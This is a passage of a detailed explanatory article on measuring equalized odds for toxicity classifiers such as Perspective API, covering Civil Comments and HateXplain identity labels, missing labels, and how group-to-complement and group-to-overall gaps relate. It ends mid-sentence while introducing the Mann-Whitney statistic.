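# Equalized odds as a fairness measure for toxicity classifiers when group labels overlap or are missing

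## What equalized odds asks of a toxicity classifier

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that a classifier meets when, among cases of the same true class, such as borrowers who will repay a loan, it makes errors at the same rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with decisions about loans, jobs and university places in mind. Researchers have since applied it to toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments.

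In lending, a group is a set of borrowers. For comments, it is usually a set of texts that mention an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, and the record of those mentions is incomplete. In the Civil Comments data, which contains about 1.8 million comments from online forums, human raters checked only about a quarter for identities. A comment can also mention several identities at once. In the IBM Research study *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) argued that one can still estimate equalized odds from such data. Whether they are right depends on which rates equalized odds compares, and over which comments.

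### From a text to a decision

A toxicity classifier takes a short text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

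*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service scores only the text of a comment and takes no account of the sender, the target or the conversation so far, so the same sentence gets the same score whoever posts it. The scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, which no real forum resembles. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic, or that 80% of readers would call the comment toxic.

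To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold t and flag every comment that scores above it. Talk, a commenting system for publishers, came with a default of 0.8. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose text exceeds the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite; if the new version still exceeds it, the system withholds the comment and sends it to a moderator. Other sites delete flagged comments automatically. A threshold of 0.7 is common in research, though many papers do not report theirs. Raising t lets more abuse through but flags fewer harmless comments.

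X is the text of a comment, and Y is its true toxicity label, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. Ŷ is the classifier's decision, 1 if it flags the comment and 0 if it does not. A is the group, 1 if the comment mentions the identity in question and 0 if it does not. Comments with A = 0 are called the complement. Y is treated as the true label, but it comes from human raters. Baldini and colleagues count a comment as toxic when its rated toxicity is above 0.5. This cut-off is separate from t, the threshold that determines Ŷ.

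Crossing Y with Ŷ gives four outcomes. A flagged toxic comment is a true positive, and a toxic comment that slips through is a false negative. A flagged non-toxic comment is a false positive, and one that the classifier leaves alone is a true negative. Two rates summarise them:

- The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).
- The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).

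Each has its own denominator, so neither depends on how common toxicity is.

Services differ widely in how often they flag harmless texts and how often they miss toxic ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024, partly on 50,000 Civil Comments texts, half of them toxic. Google's general text moderation service flagged 58.4% of the harmless texts and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones, while Perspective API flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems, including large language models, and found that they classified identical content quite differently, with the largest differences for certain demographic groups. A fairness figure therefore applies only to the classifier and threshold for which it was measured.

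### The criterion and the gap

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as a conditional independence: Ŷ and A are independent given Y. When all three variables take only the values 0 and 1, this comes down to two equations, one for each value of y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires the group and its complement to have the same true positive rate when y = 1 and the same false positive rate when y = 0. The decision may still be correlated with the group, but only through the true label. A classifier that is always right satisfies both equations.

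Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for y = 1. They had in mind settings where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that people who deserve a loan get one equally often across groups. In toxicity work Y = 1 means abuse, so equal opportunity guarantees that the classifier catches abuse equally often across groups but doesn't limit how unevenly it flags harmless comments. Anyone mainly worried about silencing harmless speech needs the equation for y = 0.

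No real classifier satisfies the equations exactly, so studies report the size of the violation. The equalized odds gap, as Baldini and colleagues define it, is the larger of two absolute differences between group and complement:

gap = max( |TPR₁ − TPR₀| , |FPR₁ − FPR₀| ),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and the subscript is the value of A. The table works this through for 100,000 comments. The counts are invented, but the proportions are realistic: 8% of all the comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, and 4% mention religion.

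| | Mentions religion (A = 1) | Does not (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 600 | 5,040 |
| Toxic, missed | 200 | 2,160 |
| Non-toxic, flagged | 480 | 4,440 |
| Non-toxic, left alone | 2,720 | 84,360 |
| All comments | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| True positive rate | 600 / 800 = 75% | 5,040 / 7,200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 480 / 3,200 = 15% | 4,440 / 88,800 = 5% |
| Share flagged | 27% | 9.9% |

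The true positive rates differ by 0.05 and the false positive rates by 0.10, so the gap is 0.10, the larger of the two. Some studies average the two differences instead, which here gives 0.075. The average is always between half the maximum and the maximum, but a small difference in one rate can partly hide a large difference in the other. Baldini and colleagues chose the maximum because it emphasizes the larger discrepancy. For a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT, they report gaps of 0.18 for religion and 0.10 each for race and gender.

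In the table, a harmless comment is three times as likely to be flagged if it mentions religion. A moderator who sees only flagged comments could easily miss this harm, because 44% of the flagged comments about religion are harmless, compared with 47% of the other flagged comments. The share is slightly lower for religion because toxicity is more common among comments about religion in this example (20% against 7.5%), so a larger proportion of their flags are justified.

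Equalized odds scores from different papers are not always comparable. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, compare each group's rate with the rate over all comments, add up the absolute differences across groups, and then add the totals for the two kinds of rate. Their unmodified classifier scores 0.508, which is not comparable with Baldini's 0.18 because a sum over groups grows with the number of groups.

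No version of equalized odds accounts for how good the classifier is. A classifier that flags nothing is useless, but its true and false positive rates are zero for every group, so the gap between groups is also zero. The gap is therefore meaningful only alongside the rates themselves.

Equalized odds also cannot show what caused a difference in error rates between groups. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ, not on the wording of X or how the model works. Outsiders can therefore audit a closed service from its decisions alone. But Hartmann and colleagues note in their audit that if comments about one group include more borderline cases, error rates for that group will rise even if the classifier is not reacting to the identity itself.

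### What each error costs

A false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because it names an identity. When such errors cluster on one topic, harmless talk about that topic gets harder to publish, and the people with most reason to discuss it are harmed most. The pattern persists in newer systems. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services and found that they wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more often than other speech.

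A false negative means an abusive comment stays up. People who read it may feel threatened or disrespected, and some leave the platform. If a classifier misses a larger share of the abuse in comments about one group, members of that group get less protection than everyone else.

One system can make both errors against the same people. The 2025 audit found that the services over-flagged content related to LGBTQIA+ people and also missed hate speech against them that relied on insinuation rather than slurs. This is a fair argument for testing both error rates, as equalized odds does, instead of only one, as equal opportunity does.

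The gap counts a difference of 0.10 the same in either rate, although the practical stakes may be very different. In the table, lowering the false positive rate for religious comments to 5% would spare 320 harmless comments, while the difference in true positive rates amounts to 40 toxic ones. The gap also does not reflect what happens after a comment is flagged. Under Talk's procedure, a commenter whose harmless comment is flagged gets a warning and may have to wait, whereas a site with automatic deletion would remove the comment.

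### Why equal flagging rates are a poor demand

Statistical parity, which Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity, is a simpler fairness measure under which the classifier flags the same share of comments in every group. It requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0). This condition does not include Y, so it has the practical advantage that people can check it without knowing which comments are toxic.

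Toxicity is not equally common across groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the Jigsaw paper that introduced the identity labels for Civil Comments, reports that raters judged 8.0% of all comments toxic, but 13.7% of those that mention women, 15.0% of those that mention men and 28.4% of those that mention homosexuality. The most likely reason is that people often attack some identities, so a larger share of the comments about them is abusive.

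Suppose a classifier had to flag comments about homosexuality at the general rate of 8%. Of the 10,997 such comments, about 3,120 are toxic. The classifier would flag only about 880, so even if every flag were correct, it would miss more than 70% of the toxic comments, and the group that attracts the most abuse would be the least protected. Reaching parity by flagging more of the other comments is no better. In the religion example, a perfect classifier flags 20% of the comments in the group. To flag 20% of the comments outside the group as well, it would have to flag at least 12,000 harmless ones.

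Hardt and colleagues raise a second objection, which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and others. Parity constrains how many cases a classifier selects, but not which ones. A classifier could flag comments about religion at random, identify toxic comments accurately among all other comments, and still satisfy parity if it flagged the same percentage of each group. Equalized odds rules this out because random flagging would give the religious comments different error rates. It also lets flagging rates differ to the extent that true toxicity differs, which makes it the more sensible requirement for comment data.

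### A mention is not an author

The group label A does not record who wrote the comment. The raters who labelled Civil Comments answered questions such as which genders a comment refers to, and Baldini and colleagues state that they had no demographic information about the writers. They wanted a classifier's performance not to change because a text touches on religion, race or gender, which is a narrower aim than fairness between people.

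A records which identities a comment mentions, not who wrote it or whom it targets. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes Civil Comments, prints two harmless examples. One begins "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses", so the writer declares an identity. The other contains the question "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" It mentions two identities but gives no clue to the writer's own. Both count only as mentions under A. A comment that mentions Muslims may insult them, defend them or insult somebody else.

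Authorship and mention are still related because people write about their own lives, so a classifier that over-flags comments about gay men probably also over-flags comments by gay men. Proebsting and colleagues describe a history of wrongful flagging of content both "by and about" marginalised identities. But the equalized odds gap measures only how the classifier treats comments about a group. How much of the gap falls on the group's members depends on who writes those comments, which the data do not record.

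Equalized odds doesn't detect some unfairness to authors. In their review of Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues report that several studies found that classifiers over-flag African-American English. A post in that dialect about football or the weather mentions no identity, so it falls in the complement of every identity group. The complement's 5% false positive rate in the table is an average, and it would be the same if the rate were 20% for a small number of writers in one dialect and slightly under 5% for everyone else. Over-flagging these posts can even shrink the gap between an identity group and its complement, because it raises the complement's false positive rate.

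## How comments get identity labels, and which labels are missing

Every comment in the invented table had a known value of A, but most comments in the Civil Comments data do not. Anyone comparing a group with its complement has to classify these unlabeled comments somehow. Analysts often count them as mentioning no identity, sometimes without noticing.

### The comments and their toxicity ratings

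When Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites, shut down in 2017, the company left its public comments in an open archive. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The archive has no user IDs. The people who later rated a comment for toxicity did not see the comment it replied to.

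Jigsaw sponsored the ratings and released the data in 2019 for a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The usual figure of 1.8 million comments covers only the training set (1,804,874). Two test sets of 97,320 comments each bring the total to just under two million. All the comments have toxicity ratings, but only 448,000, or 22%, have identity ratings. Borkan and colleagues compare 450,000 identity-rated comments with a total of 1.8 million, which would be a quarter, but their 450,000 seems to include comments from the test sets. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, also give 22%.

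Raters labeled each comment's toxicity as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Each comment went to three to ten people, except for a few that went to thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The toxicity score is the fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic, so 7 out of 10 gives 0.7.

To get the true label Y, an analyst cuts this score at 0.5, but the rules differ on a score of exactly 0.5. Baldini's rule counts a comment as toxic if its score is above 0.5, while the competition's rule, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, was 0.5 or more. If two of four raters call a comment toxic, it is non-toxic under Baldini's rule and toxic under the competition's. With so few raters per comment, such ties can easily happen.

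### The identity questions

The identity questions covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability, and raters selected every option that applied. The released data have 24 identity fields, including catch-all options such as "other religion". Borkan and colleagues could have searched for identity words far more cheaply, but they would have missed phrases like "people who do not believe in any god".

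Each identity also gets a score, which is the fraction of identity raters who ticked it. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) applies the same 0.5 cut-off to these scores as to toxicity, so a comment counts as mentioning Muslims if more than half of its identity raters ticked "Muslim".

Baldini and colleagues merge the identities into three broad groups, partly because most single identities cover well under 1% of the data. A comment belongs to the religion group if it has a label for any religion or for atheism. The race group works the same way, and the "gender" group also includes sexual orientation. Their printed list of religious labels leaves out Muslim, but their main text uses it as an example, so the omission is probably a mistake.

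### Which comments raters saw

Borkan and colleagues write that Jigsaw used models built from earlier rounds of identity labelling to preselect some of the 450,000 comments, so that raters would see identity content often. In a purely random sample, most comments would have mentioned no identity.

They do not report how many comments the models preselected, or how the models chose them. Jigsaw's other documents add little. Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments* reproduces the competition's data description, which mentions only that "a subset of comments" has identity labels. Baldini and colleagues cite Jigsaw's FAQ for the statement that the labels came from "a combination of automation and crowdsourcing". The Hugging Face card lists no column that marks preselected comments, so analysts cannot exclude them.

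The identity-rated comments therefore can't safely be treated as a random sample of the two million. They almost certainly contain more identity mentions than the rest, because the preselection was meant to find them. Preselection can also bias a group's measured error rates if the models tended to select comments on which the toxicity classifier's error rates differ from those on the group's other comments.

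The number of identity-rated comments also depends on the release. The competition's first release had roughly 250,000, according to VentureBeat. Vasserman gives about 360,000 in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides about Jigsaw's work. A missing identity label in one release may only mean that nobody had asked the identity questions about that comment yet.

### A blank is not a zero

The first comment in the training set shows what a missing label looks like. It is a friendly remark about somebody's idea, and the Hugging Face card prints the full record. These are the fields that matter here:

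| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text (part) | "would you want your mother to read this??" |
| Toxicity score | 0.0 |
| Number of toxicity raters | 4 |
| Number of identity raters | 0 |
| Female | blank |
| Male | blank |
| The other 22 identity fields | blank |

Each blank appears in the file as "NaN" ("not a number"), which data software uses to mark a missing value. Four people rated the comment for toxicity, and none found it toxic. Nobody answered the identity questions. If somebody had, they might well have ticked "female", because the comment mentions a mother.

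An identity field without a clear majority for a mention can be in one of three states, and analysts often merge them:

| State | Number of identity raters | Score for the identity | What a 0.5 cut-off makes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated and absent | 1 or more | 0 | No mention |
| Never rated | 0 | Blank | No mention, if blanks become zeros |
| Rated with disagreement | 1 or more | Between 0 and 1 | A mention or no mention, depending on the score |

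Only "rated and absent" is evidence that a comment belongs to the complement. Even then, the evidence is the judgement of a few people.

Raters often disagree even when a comment plainly mentions a group. Tencent Cloud's *Kaggle* (2019) reproduces an example from the competition's data page, a message of support to the "LGBT community" that scores 0.8 for homosexual, 0.6 for bisexual and 0.3 for transgender. The comment falls below the cut-off for the transgender group, even though the T in LGBT stands for transgender. In Hugging Face's *civil comments gender*, a comment about girls forced into marriage scores 0.6 for female. If a few more raters had overlooked the mention of girls, this comment would have fallen below the cut-off for its group too.

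Every record gives the number of identity raters, so analysts can tell whether a comment was never rated for identity or was rated and found not to mention a group. Research code from the Community Data Science Collective keeps only comments with at least one identity rater, and TensorFlow offers the identity-rated comments as a separate dataset. Analysts who handle the unrated comments properly can still end up with different groups. The analysis on Tencent Cloud also drops unrated comments, but it then counts any score above zero as a mention, so it would put the message to the LGBT community in the transgender group.

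### The recorded complement

Many analyses need all the comments, including those that nobody rated for identity. The simplest way to keep the unrated comments is to replace every blank with a zero. An analyst can also treat blanks as zeros by accident. In common data software, testing whether a blank is at least 0.5 returns "false", so code that uses this test to select the religion group also puts every unrated comment in the non-religion group.

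The recorded complement is all comments without a positive identity label. It contains the comments that raters checked and found to mention no religion, those whose score fell below the cut-off, and all those that nobody checked. Some of the unchecked comments do mention religion, so they are recorded outside a group they belong to.

This unchecked part is large in the test set that Baldini and colleagues use. Of its 97,320 comments, 3,316 have a religion label, which leaves 94,004 in the recorded complement. Only about 21,500 comments in each test set have identity ratings, so raters checked roughly 18,000 of the 94,004 and recorded no mention of religion. Nobody checked the other 76,000 or so, which means about four-fifths of the recorded complement for religion is there by default.

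It is unknown how many of those 76,000 comments mention religion. About 15% of the identity-rated comments do. If the same share held for the unrated ones, they would include about 11,700 comments on religion, more than three times as many as the labelled group and about one in eight of the recorded complement. That estimate is probably too high, because preselection raised the share among rated comments. But some of the unrated comments surely mention religion, and Baldini and colleagues say that their "non-religion" comments include some that do.

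Goyal and colleagues faced the same gap in the labels when they needed comments about African American and LGBTQ people for a study of raters. They supplemented the dataset's labels with models that detect identity mentions. However, they selected their 8,500 "identity-neutral" comments by excluding only those labelled for these identities, so the sample may include comments that mention them but weren't labelled.

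### How large and how toxic the groups are

Borkan and colleagues give the size and the toxic share of several groups. The last column multiplies the two:

| Group | Labelled comments | Toxic share | Toxic comments (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | 144,400 |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.68% | 7,310 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.03% | 6,690 |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% | 3,120 |
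| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% | 530 |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% | 290 |

Comments labelled heterosexual are almost three times as likely to be toxic as comments in general, although heterosexual people are not a common target of abuse. The figures don't show why, but one plausible reason is that people seldom use the word "heterosexual" except in arguments about sexual orientation, and those arguments turn nasty.

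The 8.00% in the first row doesn't depend on identity labels, because raters judged every comment for toxicity. The other percentages describe only comments with a positive identity label, so the toxic share among all comments that mention homosexuality, for example, could be higher or lower than 28.38%.

The two test sets combined contain about 260 comments labelled transgender and 140 labelled heterosexual. These figures come from subtracting Borkan's training counts from the totals for training and test sets given by Duchêne and colleagues. The competition scored entrants only on identities with more than 500 test examples, so neither group counted towards the result.

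### HateXplain, where every post has identity ratings

Baldini and colleagues also use a second dataset, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which has the opposite profile. Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, using a list of words associated with abuse. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and selected the communities involved. A community counts if at least two of the three workers chose it. Mathew and colleagues set aside 919 posts on which the three workers each chose a different class, leaving 19,229.

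Annotators answered the same identity questions for every post in HateXplain, so no post has blank identity labels that could be turned into zeros. The same word list was used to select posts in a group and posts outside it, and it did not affect which of the selected posts got identity labels.

The proportions are also very different:

| | Civil Comments test set | HateXplain test set |
|---|---|---|
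| All items | 97,320 | 1,924 |
| Religion | 3,316 (3.4%) | 468 (24.3%) |
| Race | 1,911 (2.0%) | 685 (35.6%) |
| Gender | 4,367 (4.5%) | 375 (19.5%) |

Baldini and colleagues merge "hateful" and "offensive" into one toxic class. Under that definition, about 59% of HateXplain is toxic, compared with 8% of Civil Comments.

The identity labels have slightly different meanings in the two datasets. Mathew and colleagues describe the task in one place as selecting the communities a post mentions, and in another as deciding which groups the abuse targets. A post that insults a politician and mentions Muslims in passing could get different labels under these two descriptions. The gender group also differs, because in HateXplain it covers only men and women and leaves out sexual orientation. The "gender" gaps in the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

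A fully labelled dataset can also contain wrong labels. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model's predictions differed from HateXplain's class labels, and they judged 335 of the cases problematic.

Group size also affects how much each group influences a classifier's overall error rate. More than a third of the HateXplain test posts concern race, so the overall rate depends heavily on how the classifier handles them. In Civil Comments, comments labelled for race make up 2% of the test set and have much less influence.

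## The criterion written as separate conditional rates

Equalized odds, as defined so far, compares a group with its complement. This is awkward with Civil Comments, because nobody checked most of the comments in the recorded complement for group membership. Another form of the criterion compares the group with all comments. A classifier satisfies both forms or neither, but when it fails, the two forms give different gaps, and the difference between them grows with the size of the group.

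### Each group against all comments

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, wanted to train classifiers under fairness constraints. They write equalized odds as

E[Ŷ | A = a, Y = y] = E[Ŷ | Y = y], for every a and every y.

E is the expected value, which here is an average. Because Ŷ is either 0 or 1, its average over a set of comments is the share the classifier flags. With y = 1, the left side is the true positive rate in one group and the right side is the true positive rate over all toxic comments. With y = 0, both sides are false positive rates. Statisticians call averages like these conditional moments, so this is the moment form of equalized odds.

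The moment form follows from the requirement by Hardt and colleagues that Ŷ and A be independent given Y. Under this requirement, a mention of religion makes a flag neither more nor less likely among comments of equal toxicity, so the rate in the group must equal the rate in the whole toxicity class. The moment form is equivalent to the two equations for group and complement. If the group and its complement both have the overall rate, their rates are equal, and if their rates are equal, the whole class has that rate.

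With |A| groups there are 2|A| equations, one per group for each toxicity class. Agarwal and colleagues split each equation into two inequalities, so a designer can allow a small violation in either direction. Comparing each group with the overall rate also requires fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of groups. With ten groups, it takes 10 comparisons per toxicity class instead of 45.

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend this form to classifiers with more than two classes. For each true class, the classifier must assign every possible label at the same rate in the group as overall. With HateXplain's original classes (hateful, offensive and normal), that would make nine equations per community. A classifier that labels offensive posts "hateful" more often when they concern Muslims would violate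 these equations. Baldini's merged toxic class hides this error, because both labels count as toxic.

### The data behind each rate

For one group and one toxicity class, three rates matter: m₁ in the group, m₀ in the complement and m over all comments. The group share π, which is the fraction of the class that belongs to the group, connects them. The four quantities need different data:

| Quantity | Comments it covers | Classifier decisions | Toxicity labels | Identity labels |
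|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | The group | Needed | Needed | A positive label on each comment used |
| m₀ | The complement | Needed | Needed | Evidence that each comment used does not mention the identity |
| m | The whole toxicity class | Needed | Needed | None |
| π | The whole toxicity class | Not needed | Needed | Labels on a representative sample |

Each row applies once to toxic comments and once to non-toxic ones, so each group has two rates of each kind and two group shares.

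In Civil Comments, an analyst who can run the classifier can calculate m from the full test set, but blank identity fields make m₀ harder to calculate. The moment form needs only m₁ and m, so Baldini and colleagues rely on it to argue that missing identity labels do not invalidate the estimate.

### How the two gaps are related

Take one toxicity class, say the non-toxic comments. Each of them either mentions the identity or does not, so the overall rate is a weighted average of the other two:

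m = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀.

Subtracting this from m₁ gives

m₁ − m = m₁ − πm₁ − (1 − π)m₀ = (1 − π)(m₁ − m₀).

The left side is the group-to-overall gap, and m₁ − m₀ is the group-to-complement gap. Unless the group makes up the whole class, the two gaps are either both zero or have the same sign. When they are nonzero, the group-to-overall gap is smaller in magnitude because the overall rate includes the group's own comments. The same steps give m₀ − m = −π(m₁ − m₀) for the gap between the complement and the overall rate.

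Suppose there are 1,000 non-toxic comments, of which 200 mention religion, so π = 0.2. The classifier flags 60 of those 200 (m₁ = 0.30) and 80 of the other 800 (m₀ = 0.10). It flags 140 of the 1,000, so m = 0.14. The group-to-complement gap is 0.20, while the group-to-overall gap is 0.16, or 0.8 times as large. The complement's rate is 0.04 below the overall rate.

An example in *Reductions*, a chapter of the user guide for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, agrees with the formula. Seven cases have a true label of 1. The classifier finds three of the four in group a and one of the three in group b, or four of seven overall. Group a's rate is 0.179 above the overall rate, and group b's is 0.238 below it. These gaps are three-sevenths and four-sevenths of 0.417, the difference between the two groups' rates.

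The formula works only if π is the group's share of the toxicity class, which can differ a lot from its share of all comments. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) uses a similar average but weights each group by its share of all cases. That is correct there because the paper averages confusion matrices, whose entries are fractions of all the cases in a group. True and false positive rates are each fractions of a single class, so their weights must come from that class.

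By Borkan and colleagues' counts, comments labelled homosexual make up 0.6% of the training data, but 2.2% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the non-toxic ones. The factor 1 − π is then 0.978 for the true positive rate and 0.995 for the false positive rate. Both are close to 1, so the choice of reference would hardly matter here if the labelled comments were the whole group.

For larger groups, measuring against all comments instead of the group's complement can change which rate determines the equalized odds gap. Suppose a group makes up 40% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones, and its true and false positive rates are 0.12 and 0.10 above those of its complement. The gap between the group and its complement is 0.12 and comes from the true positive rates. Measured against all comments, the differences shrink by 40% and 10%, to 0.072 and 0.09, so the gap is 0.09 and comes from the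 false positive rates. An analyst might therefore set out to fix a different error.

### Why group size matters

The next table starts from a group-to-complement gap of 0.10 and changes only the size of the group:

| Group share π | Factor 1 − π | Group-to-overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.097 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.010 |

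When a group makes up 3% of comments, the overall rate is nearly equal to the complement's rate, and using it understates the gap by only 0.003, which is too small to matter. A group of 35% shifts the overall rate considerably towards its own, so the comparison understates the gap by about a third. At 90%, most of the comments behind the overall rate are the group's own, so the group is compared almost entirely with itself.

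The 3% row roughly matches religion in the Civil Comments test set, and the 35% row roughly matches race in the HateXplain test set. However, the known shares for those groups are of all comments rather than of one toxicity class.

For religion, π must also include comments that mention religion but have no recorded label, because the overall rate includes them. The true share probably lies between the 3.4% of test comments with a religion label and the 15% found among identity-rated comments. That would put the factor between 0.85 and 0.97, and the loss is negligible only near 0.97.

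Group-to-overall gaps for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. Suppose a classifier has a group-to-complement gap of 0.10 for a group with a 3% share and 0.14 for a group with a 35% share. The larger group fares worse, but its group-to-overall gap is 0.091, compared with 0.097 for the smaller group, so that measure would rank the smaller group as worse off. The same problem arises when one group has different shares in two datasets.

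Dividing by 1 − π removes the distortion. In the example with 1,000 comments, 0.16 / 0.8 recovers the gap of 0.20. For a small group, a rough value of π is enough. If the true share for religion is between 3.4% and 15%, a group-to-overall gap of 0.10 corresponds to a group-to-complement gap between 0.104 and 0.118.

### Choosing a reference

Both comparisons are in common use. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and sorted the measures they found. The "false positive equality difference" and its false negative counterpart compare a group's error rate with the rate for all examples, while the "false positive rate ratio" divides the group's false positive rate by that of the remaining examples.

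Czarnowska and colleagues think the choice of reference should depend on the question. If the question is whether a model performs differently for a group than it does in general, all examples are a suitable reference. If it is whether a disadvantaged group gets worse treatment than a privileged one, the reference should be the privileged group. Baldini and colleagues wanted to know whether the presence of a topic affects error rates, so the natural comparison is with comments where the topic is absent. For that question, the overall rate is mainly a substitute that is easier to measure.

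Users may make this choice without noticing if they keep a software default. Fairlearn's function for the equalized odds difference has two options, "between_groups" (the default) and "to_overall". If the data have one group and its complement, the default gives Baldini's measure. If they have several groups, it compares the highest and lowest group rates within each toxicity class, so the result may compare Muslims with atheists rather than either group with everyone else.

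With the "to_overall" option, Fairlearn measures how far each group's rate, including the complement's, is from the overall rate and returns the largest distance. If a group makes up 70% of a class, its complement is further from the overall rate, so the function returns the complement's distance. With two groups, the result is at least half the difference between their rates. This is why Fairlearn warns that a limit of 0.01 on each group's distance from the overall rate allows two groups to differ by up to 0.02.

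### Two definitions in one paper

Baldini and colleagues use both references without connecting them. Their main text compares the group with its complement. In the appendix, where they defend equalized odds against the objection that many identity labels are missing, they measure the violation for toxic comments by

|E[Ŷ | Y = 1, A = 1] − E[Ŷ | Y = 1]|,

and do the same for non-toxic comments. This is the group-to-overall gap, so their argument is about a slightly different quantity from the one they define.

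The switch does not change whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds, because each gap is zero exactly when the other is. It does change the measured size of a violation. If their figure of 0.18 for religion with BERT is the group-to-complement gap, the group-to-overall gap would be about 0.17 with a group share of 3.4%, and about 0.15 with a share of 15%.

The switch would matter more for race in HateXplain, where it would cut the gap by about a third. But every HateXplain post has identity ratings, so an analyst can compare the group with its complement directly. The mismatch is therefore an easily repaired flaw in the argument. An analyst can state which gap the estimate refers to and, if the group-to-complement gap is of interest, divide the estimate by 1 − π.

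### Mean scores instead of decisions

The same averages work for a classifier's scores. Let R be the score of a comment before anyone applies a threshold. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, require that

−ε ≤ E[R | A = a, Y = y] − E[R | Y = y] ≤ ε, for every a and y,

where ε is the largest difference that the designer is willing to accept. They call this generalized equalized odds. The average score of non-toxic comments is a generalized false positive rate, and the average score of toxic comments is a generalized true positive rate. Replacing R with Ŷ turns the condition back into ordinary equalized odds with a tolerance of ε.

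The identity with 1 − π also holds here because it uses only averages. If harmless comments about religion have a mean score of 0.30 and other harmless comments have a mean of 0.10, a group share of 20% again gives a gap of 0.20 from the other comments and 0.16 from the overall mean. The two references are just as easy to confuse here. Baldini and colleagues, who include Wei and Ramamurthy, describe generalized equalized odds as a "between-group" difference and cite an earlier paper by Wei, Ramamurthy and others, but the condition in that paper compares each group with the overall mean.

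A small gap in mean scores does not guarantee a small gap in decisions. Suppose every harmless comment in the complement scores 0.3, while half of those in the group score 0 and the other half 0.6. Both means are 0.3, so the generalized gap is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags half of the group's harmless comments and none of the others. Conversely, if all the group's harmless comments score 0.4 and all the others score 0.1, the means differ by 0.3, but at the same threshold the classifier flags no harmless comments in either set.

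If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the mean score would equal the share flagged and the two measures would agree. Most scores from the language models that Baldini and colleagues tested were near 0 or 1. Even so, when the researchers adjusted the scores to limit the generalized gap, the ordinary equalized odds gap did not always shrink too, and they also had to try different thresholds. The mean-score version is convenient for optimization, but it does not replace checking the decisions a site will make.

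### The Average Equality Gap

Borkan and colleagues take another route and combine all thresholds into one number. They pick a toxic comment at random from the group and another from the complement, which they call the "background". If the classifier treats the two sets alike at every threshold, each comment is equally likely to have the higher score. The Positive Average Equality Gap measures the departure from even odds:

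Positive AEG = ½ − P(the complement's comment scores higher).

The Negative AEG is the same calculation for non-toxic comments. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the true label, so a Negative AEG can be greater than zero.

Estimating the probability means counting pairs. With n₁ comments from the group and n₀ from the complement, there are n₁n₀ pairs. Let U be the number of pairs in which the complement's comment scores higher, with ties counted as half. U is the Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard tool for testing whether one set of values tends to exceed another, and

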